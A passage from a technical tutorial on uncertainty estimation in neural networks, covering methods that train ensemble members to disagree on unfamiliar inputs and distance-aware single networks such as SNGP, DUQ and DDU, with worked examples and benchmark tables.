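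A developer can repeat the conditional-variance check using only the members' predictions on a familiar and a shifted dataset, without class labels. With a few thousand inputs, ten bins of average member uncertainty can replace the fitted curves, and the developer can compare the mean variance in each bin. If the two datasets match in every bin, disagreement adds little to average uncertainty on that kind of shift. If variance is clearly higher on the shifted data, disagreement adds information that average uncertainty lacks. The developer should look at the lowest bins separately, because confident errors fall there and a difference in the other bins may not apply to them. For regression, the members' average predicted variance replaces $U$.

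Adding a member of a different kind can reveal errors that the whole ensemble shares. A second architecture is often too similar, since Abe and colleagues' mixed ensembles gained no effective robustness. A model that learned from other data or works on another principle, such as a Gaussian process, a physical simulation or a network pretrained elsewhere, is less likely to make the same errors as the ensemble. Suppose that, where the ensemble's members are unanimous, the new model contradicts them on 4% of familiar inputs and 20% of shifted inputs. At least one of the two models has become less reliable, and the developer should label a sample of the conflicts to find out which. For numerical predictions, the comparison should include a constant guess with the training data's mean and variance. On PEMS, that comparison alone revealed the ensemble's failure.

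Counting confident unanimous errors requires labels from the shifted data. Suppose a developer labels 1,000 shifted inputs and finds that the ensemble is wrong on 250. On 600 of the inputs, every member chose the same class with a confidence of at least 0.9, and 90 of those predictions are wrong. If the system answers these 600 and passes the other 400 to a person, 15% of its answers are wrong, and it still lets through 36% of the ensemble's errors. Lowering the disagreement threshold would catch almost none of these errors.

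Finding no errors is strong evidence of a low error rate only if the sample is large. If 300 randomly chosen confident unanimous predictions contain no errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is still about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 such predictions without an error.

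## Training members to disagree on unfamiliar inputs

Members of an ordinary ensemble often make the same errors because training leads them all to rely on the same cue. A developer can instead train them to agree on familiar data and disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The labelled training set contains no unfamiliar inputs, so most of these methods also use a second, unlabelled dataset.

### A different label for each member

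Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2022), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, give the example of a hospital that classifies X-rays automatically and checks each weekend whether a new disease has appeared. The hospital has labelled training scans, a classifier trained on them and the week's unlabelled scans, which may include the new disease. The method has five steps:

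1. Choose a different known class for each member.
2. Give every scan in the unlabelled batch that class as its label, whether or not it is right.
3. Starting from the existing classifier, fine-tune the member on the training scans and the relabelled batch together.
4. Keep the version with the highest accuracy on held-out familiar scans.
5. Measure how far apart the members' predictions are on a new scan, and flag it if the distance is above a threshold.

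Step 4 makes the method work. Suppose the known classes are airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and the unlabelled batch also contains frogs. One member trains with the whole batch labelled as airplanes, and another with it labelled as birds. Each network fits the false label on the frogs early in training, because nothing contradicts it, but fits the false label on the cats late, because thousands of labelled cats contradict it. If training stops between those two points, both members classify a cat as a cat, but one classifies a frog as an airplane and the other as a bird.

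The distance between two members is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities, and the score is the average distance over all pairs. If each member gives the frog a probability of 0.9 for its own assigned class and 0.025 for each of the other four, the distance is 0.875. Without early stopping, the members would also disagree about cats, which would cause more false alarms.

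Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping point exists for a two-layer network if the data form clusters of similar size, each cluster belongs to one class, and few labels in any cluster are wrong. The method still worked in their experiments, which used deeper networks and data that didn't meet the cluster-size condition. The table shows results on near-OOD tests that split one dataset's classes into familiar and novel halves. Each cell gives the AUROC, followed by the share of familiar images flagged as novel when the threshold catches 95% of novel ones.

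| Dataset | Ordinary ensemble of five | One classifier trained to tell the training set from the batch | Regularised disagreement, three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.92, 31% | 0.81, 60% | 0.95, 27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80, 61% | 0.85, 57% | 0.89, 43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78, 65% | 0.66, 87% | 0.81, 59% |

On CIFAR-10, much of the regularised ensemble's gain comes from having the unlabelled batch, since the single classifier also beats the ordinary ensemble there. The single classifier loses this advantage on the other two datasets, but the regularised ensemble beats the ordinary one on all three. On CIFAR-100 it still flags 59% of familiar images as unfamiliar, too many for most uses. On a benchmark of medical images, its average AUROC was 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the best existing method.

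Half of each unlabelled batch was novel, and the test images came from the same novel classes, so the results measure how well the method finds more examples of something already in the batch, not how it would treat a class that first appears after fine-tuning. The developer has to repeat the fine-tuning for each batch, which took about five minutes on two GPUs. Țifrea and colleagues advise against using the method for real-time alarms or very rare anomalies. They also found that the pretrained transformers that did well on CIFAR did poorly on unseen digits, clothing and diseases, which look unlike the pretraining images.

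### Penalising agreement

Another approach gives the unlabelled inputs no labels and penalises members for agreeing on them. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the first member normally. They then train the second to fit the same labelled data, with an added penalty on each unlabelled input. With two classes, A and B, the penalty is

$$-\log\left(p_1(A)\,p_2(B) + p_1(B)\,p_2(A)\right)$$

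If both members give A a probability of 0.95, the penalty is 2.35. If the second member gives A only 0.05, the penalty falls to 0.10. The second member can keep the penalty low and still fit the training data if it learns another cue that predicts the labels.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which colour and shape both predict the label perfectly. If the first member uses only colour, the best second member uses only shape. The proof requires the unlabelled data to contain inputs where colour and shape predict different classes. If every unlabelled input has a combination of colour and shape seen in training, the members can't disagree on these inputs without misclassifying training data.

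One test used digits whose colour matched their class in training but was random in the test set. An ordinary network scored 12.3%, close to guessing, and the better of the two members scored 90.2%. Choosing the better member requires some labelled data in which colour and shape conflict, because both members fit the training set. The unlabelled digits on which the members are trained to disagree don't have to match the test digits. When the task used digits 0 to 4 and the unlabelled set held randomly coloured digits 5 to 9, the better member still scored 90.1%.

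Gains on natural data were less uniform. The accuracy of two-model ensembles rose from 85.8% to 87.5% on Waterbirds and from 52.0% to 52.7% on photographs of household and office objects. On Camelyon17's tissue slides, it rose from 80.9% to 91.9%, or to 85.9% when the unlabelled slides came from a different hospital than the test slides. Models with similar accuracy on familiar data vary widely in accuracy on Camelyon17's test slides, so this large gain is weaker evidence than it looks.

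Pagliardini and colleagues trained four-member ensembles on five CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as unlabelled data and then tested the ensembles on CIFAR-100 images. Most of their confidences on these images were below 0.7, whereas an ordinary ensemble had many above 0.9. Accuracy on the familiar classes was 91.2%, against 92% for the ordinary ensemble. The confidence histograms cover only the unfamiliar images, so they don't show how well a threshold would separate these from familiar ones.

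A second member can also satisfy the penalty without learning a new cue. If the unlabelled images look different from the training images, it can learn to recognise them and reverse its answer on them. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when this is easier than learning a new cue.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses a different penalty to avoid such reversals. It trains one shared network with several output layers, called heads, and penalises the mutual information between two heads' predictions on unlabelled data from the new conditions. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. With two equally common classes, it is 0.693 nats whether the heads always agree or always give opposite answers, so reversing another head's answers does not lower the penalty. Mutual information is zero if the heads agree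 half the time at random.

In the second stage, the developer labels a few of the new inputs on which the heads differ most, and keeps the most accurate head. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels. On tasks where the misleading cue predicted every training label, the method did better with four labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. Each training step takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training. The method produces one adapted model, so the disagreement is used to choose which inputs to label, not to score uncertainty later.

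### Using hard training examples instead of unfamiliar data

For a dataset as varied as ImageNet, it isn't obvious what the unlabelled set should contain. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, drop it and penalise agreement on training images that the ensemble finds hard. The weight of the penalty on image $n$ is

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\text{loss}_n}{(\text{average loss in the batch})^2}$$

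If the average loss is 0.5, an image with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 8 and one with a loss of 0.1 gets 0.4. Early in training, when the average loss might be 4, an image with a loss of 4 gets only 0.25, because a high loss at that stage is a poor indicator of how hard the image is.

Each batch penalises one random pair of members instead of all pairs, which cut the training time per epoch for five members from 585 to 53 seconds. The members also share a frozen pretrained transformer and train only its last two layers.

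To detect unfamiliar images, Rubinstein and colleagues take the highest probability that any member gives to each class and add these up over the classes. The total is close to the number of different classes the members predict. They also divide it by the number of classes, which doesn't affect the ranking. The table compares this score with the highest class probability after averaging over members, for ensembles of five members that train only their last two layers.

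| Ensemble and score | ImageNet accuracy | AUROC, iNaturalist | AUROC, OpenImages | AUROC, heaviest corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, largest probability | 85.5% | 0.958 | 0.911 | 0.835 |
| Varied hyperparameters, largest probability | 85.5% | 0.969 | 0.923 | 0.861 |
| Agree to Disagree, class count | 85.2% | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.850 |
| Hard examples, tuned for unknown classes, class count | 82.9% | 0.977 | 0.941 | – |
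| Hard examples, tuned for corruption, class count | 1.0% | – | – | 0.894 |

The ensemble in the last row is useless as a classifier because its five members predicted five different classes for nearly every ordinary ImageNet test image. The number of different classes was only slightly higher on corrupted images, but this was enough to rank them above ordinary ones. For unknown classes, the method gained 0.008 and 0.018 over ordinary members with varied hyperparameters, but it lost 2.6 points of accuracy.

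Rubinstein and colleagues also report better accuracy under shift. An ensemble of five scored 43.0% on ImageNet-A, against 37.9% for a single model, with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. If that holds up, it is a sign of the effective robustness that ordinary ensembles lack. But a developer can't count on getting both the accuracy gain and the AUROC gain from one ensemble. The supplementary results list the AUROCs from the last two rows beside an accuracy of 85.3%, so those AUROCs and the ImageNet-A accuracy must come from differently tuned ensembles.

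Detection performance also depends on the choice of score. On iNaturalist, these ensembles had an AUROC of 0.977 with the class count but only 0.586, not far above chance, with the usual entropy-based disagreement.

### Random functions that training never changes

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) describes a way to make ensemble members disagree on unfamiliar inputs without training on such inputs or penalizing agreement. Each member is the sum of two networks, $f_k(x) + g_k(x)$. The network $g_k$ has fixed random weights, and training adjusts $f_k$ until the sum fits the data. Where there are data, $f_k$ compensates for $g_k$, so the members agree. Elsewhere, training doesn't force $f_k$ to compensate, so the members keep some of their random differences.

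Osband and colleagues show that each member is an exact sample from the Bayesian posterior if the model is linear, with Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma^2$ and a Gaussian prior of variance $\lambda$ on each weight. Each member must draw its fixed weights from the prior, train on targets with fresh noise added, and penalise its trainable weights in proportion to $\sigma^2/\lambda$.

For a model with two weights, $\sigma^2 = \lambda = 1$, and nine training examples that all have the input (1, 0), the members' values for the first weight have a variance of 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1. No example involves the second weight, so the penalty drives its trainable part to zero and leaves the random part, which has a variance of 1. Without the random functions, the same penalty would set the second weight to zero in every member, so all members would predict exactly 0 for the input (0, 1).

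The disagreement at (0, 1) depends entirely on the prior variance the developer chose. For deep networks, Osband and colleagues describe the linear result as a sanity check, not a guarantee. Their experiments tested exploration, in which an agent learns by trying actions whose value is uncertain, and did not measure calibration. In a task that required swinging up a pole and balancing it, only the ensemble with random functions ever earned a positive reward.

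*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* offers a broader guarantee for a related scheme. A network learns to copy a fixed random network on the training inputs, and its error on a new input serves as the uncertainty estimate. The paper proves that this estimate never falls below the posterior uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian algorithm and that it shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The guarantee is relative to the Bayesian algorithm's uncertainty, not the actual error, so both uncertainties can be too small if the prior suits the task badly.

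### When forced disagreement does harm

Encouraging members to differ is an old way to improve ensembles of small models. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) tested it on nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers. For large networks, methods that increased diversity by weakening individual members often hurt the ensemble, while discouraging diversity often did no harm. Even mixing architectures, which doesn't weaken the members, meant giving up gains available from other choices. The study suggests using stronger members instead, even if they are less diverse.

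Pushing members to disagree may hurt a classification ensemble because their errors have less room to cancel than in regression, where one member's overestimate can offset another's underestimate. A classifier that is already nearly certain of the right answer can barely overestimate its probability. Suppose two members each give the true class a probability of 0.98, so the ensemble's squared error for that class is 0.0004. If a penalty pushes one member down to 0.80, the average becomes 0.89 and the error rises to 0.0121, about thirty times as large.

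Training the members jointly on the ensemble's loss to balance accuracy against diversity generally gives worse results than training them separately. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) traces the failure to members that inflate their apparent diversity. Suppose two members predict 10 and 14. Adding 100 to the first and subtracting 100 from the second leaves the average at 12 but raises the variance from 4 to 9,604. The added variance carries no information about the input, and it makes each member useless alone.

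These objections apply most directly to disagreement on familiar inputs. The methods described earlier are designed to apply their penalties to unfamiliar inputs, so they avoid the objections only to the extent that they separate the two kinds of input.

### Choosing a method and checking the result

| Method | Data needed beyond the training set | Compute | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised disagreement | An unlabelled batch that contains some of the new class | Brief fine-tuning of two or three networks per batch | Periodic checks for new classes |
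| Agree to Disagree | Unlabelled inputs in which cues from training conflict | One full training run per member, plus passes over the unlabelled data | Suspected misleading cues |
| Diversify and Disambiguate | Unlabelled data from the new conditions and a few labels | About twice that of one network | Adapting one model to known conditions |
| Hard training examples | None | Last layers only, on a frozen pretrained network | Large image classifiers |
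| Random fixed functions | None, but the developer must choose their scale | One extra fixed network per member at every prediction | Regression and exploration |

Any of these methods can raise disagreement without making it useful, so the developer should compare the result with an ordinary ensemble of the same size. The developer should first measure accuracy and disagreement on held-out familiar data, using the same trained ensemble that produced the detection scores. The earlier check for false alarms on blurred or darkened images matters here too, because Țifrea and colleagues report that their ensembles flag corrupted images of known classes.

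For methods that use unlabelled data, the developer can include some held-out classes in that data and reserve others for the test. If the ensemble detects the included classes well but the reserved classes no better than an ordinary ensemble does, its members have learned to recognise particular classes rather than unfamiliar inputs in general.

When the inputs still belong to known classes, a few labels show whether disagreement marks errors. If an ordinary member is wrong on 10% of the new data and the disagreement is unrelated to its errors, it will also be wrong on about 10% of the inputs where the members trained to disagree do so. The developer labels 30 of those inputs and counts the ordinary member's errors. Seven or more errors would occur less than 3% of the time if its error rate on such inputs were 10%, compared with about 98% of the time if it were 40%. The developer can also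 use these labels to check whether another member is right more often on these inputs, which would suggest that the ordinary member relies on a cue that no longer holds.

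## Replacing the ensemble with one distance-aware network

Even when ensemble members are trained to disagree, each must run on every input, so an ensemble of five needs five forward passes per prediction. Another line of research modifies a single network so that its uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training data.

### Distance awareness and feature collapse

An ordinary classifier's confidence depends on how far an input is from the boundary between classes, not on how far it is from the training data. Averaging the members of an ensemble does little to change this when they draw similar boundaries. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes an ensemble trained to separate two crescent-shaped clusters. Its members all drew nearly the same diagonal line between the classes, so the ensemble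 was uncertain along that line and certain everywhere else, even far from both crescents.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, call a model distance-aware if some summary of its prediction, such as entropy or variance, always rises with the input's distance from the training data. They justify the property with a worst-case argument. Suppose a model knows nothing about the right class of an unfamiliar input, and the label turns out to be whichever one hurts it most. With two classes, a model that gives A a probability of 0.9 risks an NLL of 2.30, while a model that gives each class 0.5 never scores worse than 0.69. The best prediction under this assumption is therefore a mixture, with $P$ as the probability that the input is familiar and $K$ as the number of classes:

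$$p(y \mid x) = P \cdot p_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) + (1-P)\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

If the model's confidence is 0.99 but $P$ is only 0.2, the confidence should be lowered to 0.60. This assumes that the model can only guess between two classes when an input is outside its training domain. The assumption is pessimistic, since a classifier that has learned trucks does little harm by confidently labeling its first pickup a truck. To estimate $P$, the model needs some notion of distance from its training data.

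A distance-aware network measures distance between features, but training can discard the information that makes an input unusual. Van Amersfoort and colleagues named this feature collapse. In their example, a patient has two measurements and only the sign of the first predicts the label. The network can ignore the second, so a patient whose second value is 1,000 times the normal spread gets the same features as one whose second value is normal. No score computed from those features will flag the patient. A doctor would want the patient flagged if the second value is a blood result, but not if it is the temperature on a distant planet.

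Liu and colleagues conclude that a network needs two properties. Its output layer must lose confidence with distance in feature space, and its feature extractor $h$ must roughly preserve distances between inputs:

$$L_1\, d(x, x') \le \lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert \le L_2\, d(x, x')$$

The lower bound in the bi-Lipschitz condition prevents feature collapse, and the upper bound prevents small changes to the input from causing large changes in the features.

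### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the training set has one example of class B at $x = -1$ and one of class A at $x = 1$. A softmax network has a single hidden unit that clips its input $x$ to the range $[-1, 1]$. Multiplying the unit's output by 4.6 gives the logit for A, so the network's confidence in A is 0.99 at $x = 1$ and at every larger $x$.

The alternative is a Gaussian process, which compares an input with each training example through a kernel, here $k(x, x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$. The kernel is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards zero with distance. The logit and its variance are

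$$m(x) = 5.8\left[k(x, 1) - k(x, -1)\right], \qquad v(x) = 1 - \mathbf{k}^\top (\mathbf{K} + \mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

Here $\mathbf{k}$ contains the kernel values between the input and the two examples, $\mathbf{K}$ contains those among the examples, and the factor 5.8 makes the confidence 0.99 at $x = 1$. The probability of A is the sigmoid of $m/\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$, where the denominator shrinks the logit when the variance is high.

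| $x$ | Softmax, probability of A | Gaussian process on $x$, variance | Gaussian process on $x$, probability of A | Gaussian process on the hidden unit, probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Far from both classes, the Gaussian process on $x$ returns to a probability of 0.5 because both kernel values approach zero. The probability is also 0.5 at the point between the classes, but the variance distinguishes the two points. The last column shows feature collapse. The hidden unit outputs 1 for every $x$ above 1, so a distance-aware output layer on top of it treats $x = 5$ as a training example.

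### SNGP: a Gaussian-process output layer

Liu and colleagues' method is the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, or SNGP. It changes an ordinary network in four places.

**Spectral normalisation of the hidden layers.** Many modern networks consist of residual blocks $h_l(x) = x + g_l(x)$, which add a correction $g_l(x)$ to their input. If the correction stretches distances by a factor of at most $\alpha < 1$, each block changes distances by a factor between $1-\alpha$ and $1+\alpha$. At every training step, SNGP estimates the largest factor $\hat\lambda$ by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. If $\hat\lambda$ exceeds a limit $c$, SNGP multiplies the matrix by $c/\hat\lambda$.

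The bound weakens quickly with depth. Over 12 blocks, $\alpha = 0.1$ keeps distances within a factor of 0.28 to 3.1, but $\alpha = 0.9$ allows them to shrink by a factor of $10^{12}$, which is almost no constraint. But a very tight limit leaves the network little freedom to learn. The extended journal version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022), therefore aims to preserve distances only approximately and tunes $c$ on validation data.

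**Random features for the output layer.** An exact Gaussian process on $N$ training examples has to invert an $N \times N$ matrix, which takes on the order of $N^3$ operations. SNGP instead computes $D = 1{,}024$ random features

$$\phi(x) = \sqrt{2\sigma^2/D}\;\cos\left(W h(x) + b\right)$$

The weights $W$ and offsets $b$ are random and stay fixed, and $\sigma$ sets the overall scale. The dot product of two inputs' feature vectors approximates their kernel value. An ordinary linear layer on these features, with logit $\phi(x)^\top\beta_k$ for class $k$, therefore behaves approximately like a Gaussian process. Training fits $\beta_k$ and the hidden layers together in the usual way.

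**Covariance update.** During the last pass through the training data, SNGP accumulates the inverse covariance of each class's output weights:

$$\hat\Sigma_k^{-1} = \tau I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{ik}(1 - p_{ik})\,\phi(x_i)\,\phi(x_i)^\top$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for training example $i$, and $\tau$ sets the starting value. Each example reduces the variance for inputs with similar features. The variance of a new input's logit is $\phi(x)^\top\hat\Sigma_k\,\phi(x)$, which is small near the training data and large away from it. For streaming data, a moving average can replace the sum.

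At prediction time, SNGP divides the logits by $\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}$. A logit of 4.6 gives a confidence of 0.99 if the variance $v$ is zero and 0.82 if it is 20. The divisor acts as a separate temperature for each input, whereas ordinary temperature scaling uses one temperature for all inputs. The developer fits $\sigma$ by minimising NLL on a small labelled set of held-out familiar data, so average confidence still depends on those labels.

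### DUQ: distance to class centroids

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), drops the softmax function. Each class $c$ has a centroid $e_c$, a point in feature space, and a weight matrix $W_c$. The network scores an input by its closeness to each centroid:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\lVert W_c f(x) - e_c \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's feature vector, $n$ is the number of dimensions in the centroid, and $\sigma$ is now a length scale. With $\sigma = 0.1$, an average squared difference of 0.005 gives a score of 0.78, and one of 0.05 gives 0.08. The predicted class is the one with the highest score, and the prediction is uncertain if that score is low. The scores don't have to sum to one, so DUQ can reject every class, which softmax can't do.

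Training treats each class as a separate yes/no question and pulls examples towards their own centroid and away from the others. Moving averages of the training features set the centroids, because centroids trained by gradient descent had made earlier networks of this type unstable. To prevent feature collapse, DUQ adds a penalty on how fast the scores change with the input:

$$\lambda\left[\left\lVert \nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c \right\rVert^2 - 1\right]^2$$

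The penalty punishes scores that change too slowly as well as those that change too fast. Punishing only fast changes did not help on the two crescents. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation speculative because the penalty affects only one direction of change at each input, so features could still collapse in the others.

On CIFAR-10, DUQ's penalty raised AUROC against house numbers from 0.861 to 0.927, close to the 0.933 of an ensemble of five. It also lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%, compared with 95.2% for the ensemble. On photographs of clothing, with handwritten digits as the unfamiliar set, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC only from 0.948 to 0.955, and both versions beat the ensemble's 0.861.

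DUQ has proved hard to scale. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that a larger DUQ network didn't converge to a usable classifier on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until the researchers replaced the gradient penalty with spectral normalisation. Even then, its AUROC on house numbers varied widely between runs (mean 0.887, spread 0.063). *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) replaces the penalty with a network that satisfies both distance bounds by construction.

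### DDU: a density for novelty, softmax for ambiguity

An ambiguous digit halfway between two DUQ centroids can be far from both, so DUQ may give it the same score as a photograph of a shoe. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, avoid this by using separate scores for novelty and ambiguity. Their method, DDU, works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary softmax classifier with residual blocks and spectral normalisation.
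2. Run the training data through it once more, and compute the mean and covariance of the features $z$ for each class.
3. Score a new input by the density of its features, $q(z) = \sum_c q(c)\,\mathcal{N}(z; \mu_c, \Sigma_c)$, where $q(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in the training data. Low density means that the input is unfamiliar, and the prediction should not be trusted.
4. If the density is high, use the softmax entropy to judge whether the input is ambiguous.

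This resembles the Mahalanobis detector, but each class has its own covariance matrix and training constrains the features. The density could also produce class probabilities, but Mukhoti and colleagues show that the parameters with which a single mixture of Gaussians best describes the features are generally not the ones with which it best predicts the label. In their example with 4% wrong labels, a mixture fitted to describe the data treated an ambiguous point as certain.

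They also show why one network's softmax entropy is an unreliable novelty score. Suppose an ensemble has the same total uncertainty about two inputs, but its members disagree more about one of them. The members' average entropy must then be lower on that input, so at least one member has lower entropy on it than on the other. A developer who had trained only that member and relied on its entropy would judge the less familiar input to be the more familiar one.

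Keeping the scores separate helps when a dataset contains many ambiguous inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues repeatedly selected the most uncertain images to label from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. With feature density as the score, accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels. With softmax entropy, which kept selecting ambiguous digits, accuracy never exceeded about 50%. Disagreement among ensemble members also worked well, but the ensemble's total uncertainty did worse than DDU.

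Real features may not fit the assumed Gaussian shape. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026), a study of brain signals, notes that methods using distances alone avoid this risk, but it also gives a reason to try DDU, since such recordings are often noisy and ambiguous.

### Results against deep ensembles

Liu and colleagues' 2022 paper compared SNGP with ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using the same architecture and ten training runs. Each dataset served as the near out-of-distribution set for the other, and images of house numbers were the far set for both.

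| Familiar data | Method | Accuracy | ECE, corrupted images | Near AUROC | Far AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 95.8% | 0.153 | 0.893 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | SNGP | 95.7% | 0.099 | 0.902 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble | 96.4% | 0.092 | 0.914 | 0.947 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of SNGPs | 96.4% | 0.042 | 0.920 | 0.967 |
| CIFAR-100 | Single network | 80.4% | 0.258 | 0.795 | 0.799 |
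| CIFAR-100 | SNGP | 80.3% | 0.060 | 0.798 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100 | Deep ensemble | 82.5% | 0.146 | 0.814 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble of SNGPs | 82.5% | 0.064 | 0.819 | 0.838 |

SNGP detected far out-of-distribution inputs better than the ensemble on both datasets, while the ensemble was more accurate and better at detecting near ones. The detection results fit SNGP's use of distance. House numbers are far from CIFAR photographs in any reasonable feature space, but an unfamiliar animal may be so close to the known ones that distance awareness helps little. On corrupted images, SNGP's ECE was close to the ensemble's for CIFAR-10 and far lower for CIFAR-100.

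On ImageNet, the ensemble was again more accurate than SNGP, at 77.9% against 76.1% on clean images and 44.9% against 41.1% on corrupted ones. On corrupted images, ECE was almost the same (0.047 for the ensemble and 0.045 for SNGP), but the ensemble had the better NLL (2.82 against 3.03). On text, with a chatbot classifier covering 150 kinds of request, SNGP's AUROC for detecting out-of-scope requests was 0.969, compared with 0.964 for the ensemble and 0.897 for a single network.

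The evidence that these gains come from preserving distances is mixed. Liu and colleagues also tested the Gaussian-process layer without spectral normalisation. In their 2020 paper, removing the normalisation raised corrupted ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.090 to 0.175. In their 2022 paper, with the same architecture, removing it raised corrupted ECE only from 0.099 to 0.100. On the 2022 chatbot task, however, the normalisation raised AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969. For ordinary photographs, the Gaussian-process layer probably provides most of the benefit.

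Mukhoti and colleagues ran all three methods on CIFAR-10, averaging 25 runs and comparing them with an ensemble of five scored by total uncertainty.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0% | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.944 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.859 | 0.868 | 0.937 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.940 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.979 |
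| Deep ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.977 |

DDU roughly matched the ensemble. SNGP's far AUROC was no better than an ordinary network's in this comparison, although Liu and colleagues had measured 0.960. The two groups scored its uncertainty differently, and the choice of score has a large effect. In the 2022 paper, a score other than the largest probability raised SNGP's far AUROC to 0.984. Comparing SNGP with an ensemble using only the largest probability for both therefore doesn't settle how well either can detect out-of-distribution inputs.

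DDU's performance also depends on the architecture. On ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because they fool networks, its AUROC was 0.594 with a ResNet-50, against 0.555 for disagreement among an ensemble of three networks. With VGG-16, which has no residual blocks, it was 0.517, against 0.566 for the ensemble. All four figures are close to chance.

Distance-aware networks predict much faster than an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues measured 3.9 milliseconds per image for a single ordinary network, 6.3 for SNGP, 8.7 for DUQ and 38.1 for an ensemble of ten. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty for Semantic Segmentation* (2021) reports that DDU took about 263 milliseconds to label every pixel in an image, compared with 275 for an ordinary network and 876 for an ensemble. SNGP and DDU train in much the same way as an ordinary network, but DUQ's gradient penalty slows training so much that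 an epoch took 103 seconds, compared with 105 for five ordinary networks.

### Good detection and poor calibration

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that detecting unfamiliar inputs is too easy a test for these methods, because a detector can do it without any reference to the classifier whose errors the user cares about. Under gradual shift, the user needs uncertainty that is high where the classifier's predictions are wrong. The paper calls this calibration, in a different sense from agreement between confidence and accuracy.

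Postels and colleagues tested DUQ, SNGP, DDU and other single-pass methods against Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and softmax entropy. They used corrupted photographs first, then tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, using corrupted real images and simulated driving conditions. The single-pass methods detected unfamiliar inputs well and scaled to street scenes, but Postels and colleagues conclude that poor calibration under shift undermines their practical use. For some ways of constraining the features, the strength of the constraint was only weakly related to either detection or calibration.

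An input's distance from the training data doesn't always indicate how likely the classifier is to get it wrong. For example, a photograph of a dog against an unusual background and one in which the dog's head is blurred may be equally far from the training data, yet the classifier is much more likely to misclassify the second. Distance-preserving features make this worse in one respect, because they retain differences that are irrelevant to the label, such as the background.

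Postels and colleagues state that earlier work had tested SNGP's calibration only on familiar data, but Liu and colleagues' 2020 paper already included corrupted images, where SNGP's ECE was 0.090 on CIFAR-10 and 0.117 on CIFAR-100, against 0.087 and 0.138 for ensembles of ten. SNGP's probabilities were therefore about as close to the observed frequencies as an ensemble's, though these figures don't show whether its uncertainty picks out the wrong predictions, which Postels and colleagues measured. The 2022 paper also recommends matching the kind of distance to the task, using distance from the class boundary for ambiguous familiar inputs and distance from the training data where shift is likely and mistakes are dangerous. SNGP's adjusted logit combines both distances.

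DDU is more exposed to miscalibration under shift because its density never changes the classifier's probabilities. Its calibration is that of a single softmax network with spectral normalisation. Liu and colleagues measured such a network's ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images at 0.150, almost the same as an ordinary network's 0.153. Mukhoti and colleagues report ECE only for clean images. DDU can reject low-density inputs, but when a corrupted image passes the threshold, the classifier's confidence is not a reliable estimate of how often such predictions are correct.

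### Pretrained networks

These methods date from 2020 and 2021, when developers usually trained classifiers from scratch and could constrain every layer. Developers now often start from a large pretrained network whose weights they don't want to change, and newer work mostly adds uncertainty estimates to networks that are already trained. DUQ and DDU remain in use as baselines, and *probly* implements both, keeping DUQ's original length scale of 0.1.

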